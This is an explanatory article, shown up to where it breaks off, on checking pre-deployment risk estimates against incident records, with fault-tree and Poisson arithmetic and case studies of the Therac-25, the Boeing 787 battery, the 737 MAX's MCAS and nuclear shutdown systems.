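# How Well Pre-Deployment Risk Estimates for Automated Systems Matched Their Later Incident Records

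## What is a pre-deployment risk estimate, and how can it be checked?

A pre-deployment risk estimate is a statement of how often a system will cause a given harm, made before or as the system enters service. It may be a number, such as one dangerous fault per million flight hours, or a rating, such as "very low". Aerospace engineers and nuclear safety analysts have produced such estimates since the 1960s. The developers of the most capable AI models now publish their own in risk reports, which make a case for how likely a model is to contribute to catastrophic harm.

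Once the system is in service, people count what goes wrong. That count is the incident record, and the amount of use it covers (flight hours, miles, conversations) is the exposure. Dividing the count by the exposure gives an observed rate to compare with the predicted rate.

Few estimates are ever checked this way. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, looked for evidence on whether quantified risk assessments match real-world risk and found very little either way. This is partly because these estimates matter most for accidents that nobody will tolerate even once. If the predicted rate is one accident per million years, forty years without an accident at one plant provide almost no evidence that the prediction was right.

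### Where the numbers come from

An estimate usually combines a model of how the system can fail, failure data for its parts, tests or simulations of the whole system, and expert judgment.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the modelling method with the longest history, lists accident sequences, gives each step a probability and combines these into an accident frequency. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explained the idea in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985) with a bridge rated for 10 tons. A traditional engineering check gives a yes-or-no answer, while a PRA might give a 10% chance that the bridge fails at 10 tons because the builders left out some reinforcing bars, a 50% chance that it fails at 15 tons and a 95% chance at 18 tons.

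For a nuclear plant, the analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draws a diagram called an event tree, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. The tree branches on whether the reactor shuts down, then on whether at least one of the two emergency pumps starts, then on whether the system that removes leftover heat keeps running. For each safety system failure, a second diagram, called a fault tree, shows the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

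The probabilities at the bottom of a fault tree come mostly from component failure data. GAO lists plant operating records, generic figures for similar parts, and expert opinion as sources. These data are good for common components such as pumps, but poor for anything new or broken down into small parts. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on the method, advises against drawing trees too deep because a valve alone has more than a hundred parts, and failure data for individual parts are very sparse or don't exist.

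In testing, engineers run the finished system in the real world or a simulated one and count the failures, without modeling how the system works inside. This can expose faults that nobody thought to include in a fault tree, but it is slow when failures are rare. A system that fails once in ten million hours will probably pass a million-hour test. Deployment simulation applies the same idea to AI. An unreleased model responds to recent real conversations, and the developer uses the results to predict how often it will misbehave after release.

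Expert judgment fills the remaining gaps. GAO found that nuclear analysts relied on it more for floods, fires and earthquakes, where there was little historical data. For some harms, the estimate is almost entirely expert judgment.

Competent teams can produce very different risk estimates for the same system. Rae and colleagues cite a series of benchmark exercises in which several teams estimated civilian deaths from a gas release at the same reference plants. The teams had the same source data but could choose their own methods. Their estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by six. Comparing estimates this way requires no incident record, but it can only provide evidence against a method. If two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, at least one is badly wrong, though agreement wouldn't show that either was right.

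### A small fault tree, and how it breaks

A hypothetical driverless airport shuttle must stop when something is on the track. Either of its two obstacle sensors can trigger the brakes. The unwanted event at the top of its fault tree is "shuttle fails to stop for an obstacle".

An OR gate goes under the top event because either of two failures is enough to cause it: neither sensor detects the obstacle, or the brakes fail. The sensor failure has an AND gate under it because both sensors have to miss the obstacle. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the brakes fail once in a million stops.

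- At the AND gate the probabilities multiply: 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million.
- At the OR gate they add (strictly, minus a negligible overlap): one in a million plus one in a million is two in a million.

If an obstacle turns up once every 1,000 hours, the shuttle should hit something about once in 500 million hours. The sensors are ordinary, and the estimated collision rate is this low almost entirely because the probabilities were multiplied together.

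That multiplication is valid only if one sensor's miss doesn't affect the chance of the other's. Suppose one miss in a hundred comes from something that blinds both sensors, such as low sun or a bad batch of lenses. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. The chance that both miss is now at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure at the AND gate. The probability of the top event rises from two in a million to about twelve in a million, and the predicted collision rate rises from one in 500 million hours to one in about 83 million.

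Adding a third identical sensor barely helps if the shared cause blinds all three, because the true figure for the whole shuttle falls only from about twelve in a million to about eleven. An analyst who ignored shared causes would calculate almost no risk from the sensor branch and report one in a million for the whole shuttle. The more backups a design has, the further a fault tree that ignores shared causes can be from the true figure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a more extreme example, with three redundant components and nothing else in the tree. If the components fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. A 1% common-cause share raises it to one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Even a 0.1% share makes it 1,000 times higher than the independent calculation.

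A 1% share is realistic for some hardware. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US nuclear regulator. For motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of failure events disable two pumps together. The share depends a good deal on the cause, and is 3.47% among failures that come from the pumps' environment and 1.94% among those that come from human error. In the same database, common-cause events in US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, so analysts have less and less data to estimate from.

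The common-cause share, meaning the fraction of failures that affect both copies at once, is harder to estimate for software. Two copies of one program tend to make the same mistake when given the same input, so the share could be close to 100% and the second copy could add almost no protection. Ma and colleagues describe a study of whether operating experience can provide such figures for digital control systems, but it was still unfinished when they wrote.

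A fault tree also includes only the faults its analyst considers realistic, which Stamatelatos and colleagues note are "not exhaustive". By convention, analysts usually leave out cases where a person actively does the wrong thing, as opposed to failing to do the right one, because they can't list all the wrong things a person might do. A way of failing that the estimate leaves out is an unmodelled cause, and it adds nothing to the predicted rate.

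### Prediction, target, requirement

People quote three different numbers as "the predicted rate". A prediction is the rate an analyst expects, a design target is the rate engineers aim for, and a regulatory requirement is the highest rate a regulator will accept.

Suppose a rule allows one dangerous fault per million flight hours. The manufacturer aims for one in ten million, and analysis of the finished design predicts one in four million. In service, the system has one such fault every two million hours. That is half the rate the rule allows, five times the manufacturer's target, and twice the predicted rate. Only the comparison with the prediction tests the forecast, and using either of the others can make a decent forecast look bad or a bad one look decent.

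The distinction is less clear in practice, because predictions are usually made to show that a system meets a target. Rae and colleagues give an example with a limit of 1 in a million per flight hour and an estimate of 0.8 in a million. If the estimate is too low by more than 0.2 in a million, an unsatisfactory system could appear to pass. The US regulator's study of five reactors had a wider margin for two of them. Their estimated risk of an early death was a tenth of the target, so an error of up to ten times would not have changed the conclusion. Even that margin is small, given how widely the benchmark teams' estimates differed.

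An analyst who knows the risk target also has an incentive to keep adjusting assumptions until the estimate meets it. Rae and colleagues list results that exactly meet an external risk target among the signs of a contrived assessment. A published "prediction" that equals the regulatory limit is probably best read as a promise to comply with that limit.

### What a fair comparison needs

A risk estimate can be checked against an incident record only if both count the same kind of event, which is often hard to ensure. "Crash" can mean any contact, a crash reported to police, or one that fires an airbag, and the rates for these are very different. Even a fixed definition can be applied incorrectly. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past safety reports in January 2023 after finding that it had counted some crashes twice and had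 included others in which no airbag or other active restraint fired, although its own definition required this. The corrections especially affected the figures for cars driving without active safety features, so anyone who had used that group as a baseline would have had to redo the comparison.

They also need the same unit of exposure. A rate per flight hour and a rate per flight differ by a factor of the flight's length in hours. Converting a failure rate per demand (per obstacle, in the shuttle's case) to a rate per hour requires knowing how often demands arise. An hourly estimate can be far too low, even with the correct sensor failure rate per obstacle, if obstacles turn up ten times as often as expected.

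A risk estimate can be checked only against the record of the same system in the same operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, users and surroundings for which it was assessed. If a manufacturer grounds a fleet after an accident and repairs the fault, the hours flown afterwards should be counted separately, because the repaired aircraft is a different system. This condition is hard to meet when software changes every few weeks. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the conditions of use as part of the claim itself, so a safety record from one set of roads and weather supports no conclusion about another without further evidence. If a system fails because its owners used it in conditions the analyst had excluded, the estimate was arguably correct, but it was useless to whoever relied on it.

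Finally, the estimate must predate the outcome. Analysts routinely and rightly update failure rates with operating experience, but an updated figure can't be tested against the same experience used to update it. For this reason, Rae and colleagues excluded the US nuclear regulator's reliability updates, which feed observed outcomes back into larger risk calculations.

### The Poisson check

With those conditions in place, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the predicted rate is one event per 10 million hours and the system has run for 1 million. The expected number of events is 0.1. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

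$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected number of events. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of no events is about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.5%. One early accident is therefore fairly ordinary bad luck, but two are strong evidence that something in the estimate was wrong.

This check can mislead in a few ways. Two accidents caused by the same hidden defect are not independent, and new systems often fail more at first, so the accident rate isn't steady. Selection is a worse problem. Suppose a hundred systems each have an accurate estimate that implies 0.1 accidents so far. About nine or ten of them will still have had at least one accident. Someone looking for failed predictions will find those systems and never hear of the rest.

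Checking an estimate also means accounting for its uncertainty. GAO described a factor of ten in either direction as a large uncertainty for a nuclear risk figure. If the prediction was "one per 10 million hours, give or take a factor of ten", its pessimistic end is one per million hours. At that rate, the chance of at least two events in a million hours is about 26%, so two accidents would count strongly against the central figure but would not rule out the pessimistic one. A rating such as "very low" is harder still to test because, until its author attaches a number, it gives no expected count to put into the formula.

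The error factor measures how far an estimate missed. It is the observed rate divided by the predicted rate, so a value above 1 means the estimate was too low. If the prediction implied 0.1 events and one occurred, the error factor is 10, but a single event leaves the true rate very uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from the rate at which the chance of one or more events would be 2.5% to the rate at which the chance of one or fewer would be 2.5%.

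| Hours run | Events expected | Events seen | Error factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 to 56 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 2.4 to 72 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 100 million | 10 | 100 | 10 | 8.1 to 12 |

With one event, the data are consistent with an estimate anywhere from four times too high to 56 times too low. With two, the interval no longer contains 1, so the estimate was very probably too low, but the size of the error is still uncertain by a factor of thirty. It takes about ten events to support a claim that the estimate was roughly ten times too low.

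When accidents are too rare to count, analysts can sometimes test the estimates lower in the fault tree. Pumps and sensors fail far more often than reactors melt down or shuttles crash, and analysts can also count precursors, which are events that went part of the way towards an accident. According to Rae and colleagues, the few studies that directly compare estimates with outcomes cover frequent events in subsystems. A good match there supports the estimates at the bottom of the tree, but it can't show that the tree includes every way an accident could happen.

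### Counts without exposure, and records with holes

A count of incidents can't test an estimated rate on its own, because a thousand crashes could be a terrible record for a small fleet but an excellent one for a large fleet. Yet the public often gets only the count. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports for automated vehicles but does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, and it says it has not adjusted the counts for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that mileage is available for only a few operators of automated driving systems (ADS). Its analysis therefore examines what kinds of crash these vehicles have when they do crash, rather than how often they crash.

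The same is true of medical devices. On its page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states that its device reports alone cannot be used to determine how common an event is. It explains that events are under-reported, some reports are inaccurate, a report doesn't prove that the device caused the event, and information on how often people use the device is missing. It also warns against using the reports to track changes in rates over time or to compare devices.

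The company that operates a system usually has the missing denominator and the detailed logs. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, because the party best placed to calculate the rate also has the most to gain from a low rate. They would keep operators involved, since a rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without them, but would have them disclose their definitions and methods so that outsiders can repeat the work.

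Records are also incomplete even when companies act in good faith. The US crash-reporting order applies to companies that "receive notice" of a crash, and NHTSA warns that the manufacturer of a privately owned car with a driver-assistance system may not know of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes that Ford learned of late. Ford found out about one in San Antonio two weeks afterwards, from a social media post, and about one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. If manufacturers can be unaware of fatal crashes for weeks, they presumably never learn of some minor ones. Crashes can also be overcounted, because NHTSA may receive several reports of the same crash and can't always match them.

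A few missing or duplicated reports shift the error factor only slightly when counts are large, but they can reverse the conclusion when counts are small. In the million-hour example, the chance of at least two accidents was 0.5% if the estimate was right. If one of the two had gone unreported, the relevant figure would be the chance of at least one accident, which is 9.5% and too high to reject the estimate.

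## When were estimates wrong by orders of magnitude?

In each case below, a few events were enough to show that an official safety figure was badly wrong. These cases are well known because the figures failed, so they show how large an error can get but not how common such errors are.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. It treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam. If the strong beam came on when the turntable was not in the X-ray position, the patient would receive a huge overdose.

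In a March 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, AECL assigned a probability of $10^{-11}$, or one in 100 billion, to "Computer selects wrong energy" and $4 \times 10^{-9}$, or one in 250 million, to "Computer selects wrong mode" (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). AECL did not justify either number.

Both estimates covered only faulty hardware and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. AECL explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Software doesn't wear out, as AECL also noted, but a programming error is present from the first day and needs only the right input to trigger it.

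The testing could not have supported such low estimates. AECL's quality assurance manager told users at a meeting that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one per 900 hours.

Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the US and six in Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation).

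| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of one arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
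| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The dose estimates are rough because clinics that re-created the faults measured very different amounts on different machines. Some overdoses may also have gone unrecognized. US hospitals did not have to report such accidents at the time, and the FDA apparently learned of the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler.

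Investigators traced the two Tyler overdoses to a timing error. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up to change the letter to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen. Meanwhile, the program was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but one routine cleared a flag too early, so the program missed any edit made after the first magnet was set. If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Nothing checked that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected prescription.

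The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler operator had become fast through practice, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, also had to practice before he could reproduce the fault at will. AECL's engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. A fault tree analyst is very unlikely to have listed "operator corrects a typing mistake in under eight seconds" as a cause of death, and a test team working slowly through the menus would have missed it too.

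A different error caused the second Yakima overdose. During setup, the program ran one routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of these passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the position for aligning patients, where there was no X-ray target. Leveson and Turner conclude that there is no way to determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three overdoses.

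The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but it injured nobody. Its independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the setup was wrong. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the Therac-20. The students were editing prescriptions in unusual ways, and the hardware stopped the beam each time.

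AECL had left many of these hardware protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Years of safe use of the related machines were therefore weak evidence that the new one was safe, because their hardware had masked software failures.

The fault tree probabilities have no units, so only a rough lower limit on the error is possible. One in 250 million could mean per hour, per treatment or per something else. If it was per hour, and all eleven machines had run day and night for four years, which is far more than they really did, the total would be about 386,000 hours and 0.0015 expected events. Only the two Tyler overdoses clearly match the event in the fault tree, and two is about 1,300 times the expected number. If the figure was per treatment, two such events would be expected in 500 million treatments, which would require every machine to give a treatment about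 every three seconds for four years.

AECL made a second bad estimate while the accidents were still happening. After the Hamilton overdose, its engineers suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. They couldn't reproduce the failure, and the company told the FDA it wasn't sure of the cause. AECL modified the switch system anyway, and in September 1985 it told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude".

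The first Yakima overdose came three months later, on a machine with these modifications, and three more followed at Yakima and elsewhere. There were two known overdoses before the fix and four after it, which is inconsistent with a 100,000-fold improvement. The calculation might have been right for switch failures, but Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

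This claim also made the accidents harder to notice. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns, the staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it to compare the pattern of its wires with the burns. AECL wrote to them that no machine malfunction could have caused the damage. The hospital's physicist later explained that, with such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The staff therefore recorded the cause as unknown, which kept an event that might have disproved the very low estimate out of the incident record. They looked again only after a second overdose a year later.

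AECL completed a new safety analysis in 1988. It gave software events a "generic failure rate" of $10^{-4}$ per hour, or one per 10,000 hours, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article. If the 1983 figures were also per hour, the new rate was 25,000 times the old one for selecting the wrong mode and 10 million times the old one for selecting the wrong energy.

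If each machine was in use for 2,000 hours a year, the new rate implies about two software failures a year across all eleven machines, roughly in line with the accidents. But AECL had justified the rate by the software's past performance, so this match doesn't show whether the rate could predict failures. Leveson and Turner object to using one rate for every kind of software error, which they compare to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car. Their criticism is fair, but a crude rate based on experience was still far better than the two precise figures that ignored programming errors.

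The new analysis also led to changes that relied less on estimated failure rates. An outside consultant inspected the code and could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy. AECL therefore fitted those functions with interlocks that worked independently of the computer, much like the ones it had originally left out.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of eight cells each. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. A damaged cell can go into thermal runaway, in which it heats itself uncontrollably, and then vent hot gas and electrolyte.

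In Boeing's safety assessment, venting with smoke but no fire was "hazardous" and had to occur less than once per 10 million flight hours, while venting with fire was "catastrophic" and had to occur less than once per billion. In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Boeing predicted cell venting about once per 10 million flight hours, which was about the same as the limit for venting without fire. Rae and colleagues list a prediction that matches the limit as one of their warning signs, although the NTSB considered the method of calculation consistent with industry practice.

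On January 7, 2013, cleaners in Boston found smoke in a parked Japan Airlines 787, and a mechanic then saw two flames on the auxiliary battery's case. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed during a domestic flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. That battery vented smoke but did not catch fire. By then, the worldwide 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded US 787s the same day, and regulators elsewhere also grounded theirs.

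| Event | Rate in the safety assessment | Expected in 52,000 hours | Seen | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell venting | 1 per 10 million hours (prediction) | 0.0052 | 2 | 385 | 47 to 1,390 |
| Venting with fire | 1 per billion hours (limit) | 0.000052 | 1 | 19,000 | 490 to 107,000 |

For venting, the ratio measures a real error in the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about one in 74,000. Even at ten times the predicted rate, the chance would have been only about one in 770. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) did a similar calculation with 50,000 hours and found a rate 400 times the predicted one.

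If Boeing meant its rate to apply to each battery rather than each aircraft, the exposure doubles and the error factor falls to about 190. If both batteries shared a manufacturing defect, the two events weren't fully independent, but the estimate should have covered such a defect.

The ratio for fire is still informative, but it needs more caution because it comes from a single event and compares the record with a limit. Boeing had identified overcharging as the only known way for a cell to vent with fire, and designed the battery's protections to make an overcharge extremely rare. The NTSB found no sign of overcharging in Boston, where the failure began with a short circuit inside one cell and then spread. The overcharge protection appears to have worked. Because the fire came from an unmodelled cause, even a perfectly accurate overcharge rate would not have helped predict it.

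#### Where one in 10 million came from

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, based the predicted venting rate on about 14,000 similar cells that had been used in industry but never in an aircraft. None was known to have failed. No failures doesn't mean a rate of zero, so the company's engineers calculated the highest rate that was still reasonably consistent with seeing none. They used a confidence level of 60%, well below the 95% that statisticians more often use.

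A rough reconstruction shows how this can lead to a figure like Boeing's. At 60% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.92 divided by the total running time. If the 14,000 cells had run for an average of one year each, or about 120 million cell-hours, the limit would be about 7.5 failures per billion cell-hours. With sixteen cells per aircraft, that is about 1.2 per 10 million flight hours. The one-year figure is only a guess, and GS Yuasa also adjusted for the size of the cells, so the close match may be a coincidence.

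The Japanese investigators rightly criticized the 60% confidence level, but moving to 95% would have raised the estimate only by a factor of about 3.3, and it was too low by a factor of several hundred. Most of the error presumably came from treating industrial cells as a good guide to aircraft cells. Their chemistry was not identical. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two would be charged, discharged and stressed, and pointed out that only the aircraft cells would repeatedly change altitude.

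Cold may have mattered too. The Japanese investigators noted that all the failures happened in January and that charging a cold cell can deposit lithium metal inside it. But neither investigation established what caused the short circuits, so nobody can say which difference between the two uses was responsible.

#### A single nail test

Boeing also misjudged what would happen after one cell failed. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell vented smoke and the neighboring cells grew hotter but didn't vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell and cause no fire. It presented the result to the FAA, which agreed to leave this kind of test out of the certification program. The fault tree contained no branch for a failure spreading from cell to cell.

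The test used an early version of the battery, was not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and left out the ground wire that connects the battery's case to the aircraft. After the accidents, Japanese investigators repeated the experiment on three batteries. The failure spread to other cells in the two with a ground wire but not in the one without. They think the damaged cell swelled until it touched a metal bar in the case. With the ground wire attached, a current of around 1,000 amps could flow through that contact, and the resulting arcs heated the neighboring cells.

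The ground wire can't be the whole explanation, because when the NTSB and its contractor tested a battery without a ground wire at 158°F, the maximum operating temperature, the failure spread to every cell. Boeing had set the same limit as for older nickel-cadmium batteries, although the new cells began to heat themselves at 144°F. A few more nail tests, at different temperatures and with the battery wired as on the aircraft, would very likely have exposed the problem before the 787 entered service.

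The spread of failure between cells explains why one bad cell could destroy a whole battery, but not why venting was hundreds of times more frequent than predicted, because a battery counts as having vented once a single cell does. Boeing and its suppliers were wrong about both the frequency of the failure and its consequences, and correcting one estimate would not have corrected the other.

Boeing then redesigned the battery with better insulation between cells and put it in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. In January 2014, a cell vented in a parked 787 at Narita, near Tokyo. The other seven cells survived, and the enclosure kept the electrolyte out of the cabin. By then, the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours.

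The Japanese investigators count this as the third event against the original prediction, but it fits better in a separate count because the battery had changed. One event in roughly 200,000 hours is still about 50 times the original predicted rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 280 times. So venting was probably still more frequent than Boeing had first predicted, but it had become much less dangerous. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that the 787 as a whole had "met its intended safety level", which is hard to reconcile with the original battery's record.

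### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's most serious error on the 737 MAX was misjudging how severe a failure would be, much more than how often it would happen. Aviation rules set a failure's permitted frequency according to its severity. In the scheme that applied to the 787, a "major" failure may occur up to about once per 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once per 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one, which normally means a lost aircraft and many deaths, once per billion. Engineers therefore have to classify a failure's severity before they can judge whether it is rare enough. Rating a catastrophic failure as major raises the permitted rate by a factor of 10,000.

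The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in an extreme maneuver, assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and it began carrying passengers that May. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed after takeoff, killing all 157 aboard. Both crews were trying to counter software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

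In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure list faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes of the two crashes. They describe how the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and a test scenario in which a Boeing pilot found a ten-second response "catastrophic". The failure's mild classification therefore depended largely on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. If they often took longer, the same failure belonged in the class with a limit of one per billion hours.

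The exposure figures for the 737 MAX are less certain than those for the 787. ProgramBusiness, in *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, reports that industry officials using unofficial data estimated the aircraft's rate at about two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded it. Since the aircraft had crashed twice, that implies about a million flights, or about 2 million flight hours if flights averaged two hours.

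In that time, the limit for major failures would have allowed about 20 unwanted activations, and the limit for catastrophic failures would have allowed 0.002. The two known activations were within the first limit but exceeded the second by a factor of about 1,000. Two is a minimum, because crews may have recovered from others. Boeing had rated unwanted activation as a major failure, so someone who checked only the frequency of activations against that rating could have found nothing wrong, even after 346 deaths.

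Because these are limits rather than predictions, the factor of 1,000 doesn't measure prediction error. The FAA made a numerical prediction only after the first crash.

#### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

About a month after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate how many more fatal accidents MCAS would cause if nobody fixed it. They predicted 15.4 over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every three years, according to *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX at once.

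The next crash came a little over three months after the analysis, in March 2019, when the fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft, or about a twelfth of the 4,800 in the calculation. Spreading the 15.4 accidents evenly over the 45 years and scaling down to the actual fleet gives about 0.007 expected crashes in those three months. The figure implied by the analysis would be somewhat higher, perhaps double, because the fleet would take years to reach full size, so the same 15.4 accidents would come from fewer aircraft. The analysis therefore implied a probability of around 1% for a crash that soon. This suggests the risk estimate was too low by a factor somewhere near 100, but with only one event, the factor could be anywhere from about two to several hundred.

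Another reason to think the estimate was too low is that it assumed a fleet with no improvements, while the real crews had been warned. A week after the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive, and Boeing had agreed to tell crews around the world how to respond to the fault. If the instructions helped at all, the risk from December to March should have been lower than calculated.

An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* defended the decision, saying the agency had known from the start that an unsafe condition existed and that the analysis had helped it decide what to do. The representative added that such analyses often overstate the danger, which may be true in general, but this one almost certainly understated it.

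The forecast of fifteen fatal crashes was alarming and gave good reason to fix the fault quickly. But averaged over 45 years, it made the next few months look fairly safe, and the FAA relied on instructions to pilots until Boeing could change the software. The original certification had made much the same assumption, that pilots would handle the fault correctly, and it had failed, though crews had now at least heard of the problem.

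In the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an expert panel later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, although that analysis had prompted the review.

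## Did nuclear plants and automatic shutdown systems fail as rarely as predicted?

Predictions for automatic shutdown systems are easier to check than predictions of meltdowns. A reactor may need its shutdown system several times a year, and operators test the system's parts every few months, so analysts have some failures to compare with their predictions.

### Shutting down on demand

In Westinghouse's pressurized-water reactors, sensors feed two separate sets of electronics, and each set can open its own circuit breaker. If either breaker opens, the control rods lose the power that holds them up and drop into the core, which stops the chain reaction.

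Until about 1969, analysts thought a reactor's shutdown system had so many backups that it would fail when needed less than once in a million years. Then the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that common-cause failures might make the true figure higher. Several groups tried to estimate it over the next decade. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists their results. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

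| Estimate | Failures per 100,000 demands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1973 | 6.9 | Two failures in 1,627 reactor-years, about 1,000 of them naval |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 3.6 | Fault tree with component data |
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), 1976 | 0.3 | No failures in 110,000 shutdowns, 75,000 of them naval |
| NRC, 1978 | 11 | One failure in about 700 reactor-years |

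The highest figure is almost 40 times the lowest, mainly because the groups disagreed about which reactors and which failures to count. The two possible failures were at the German Kahl plant in 1963 and the N-Reactor in Washington State in 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission counted both, the NRC counted only Kahl, and EPRI, the industry's research body, counted neither. One article at the time suggested leaving shutdown failures out of the statistics, according to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. The NRC also recommended using 3 per 100,000 instead of 11, to allow for improvements it expected.

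EPRI thought even the mid-range estimates were too pessimistic. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article on EPRI's work, argued that the models predicted significantly more failures than had occurred.

#### Salem

On February 25, 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The shutdown system sent a valid signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. Each breaker had two release mechanisms. The automatic signal triggered only one, which failed in both breakers. The manual switch triggered both mechanisms.

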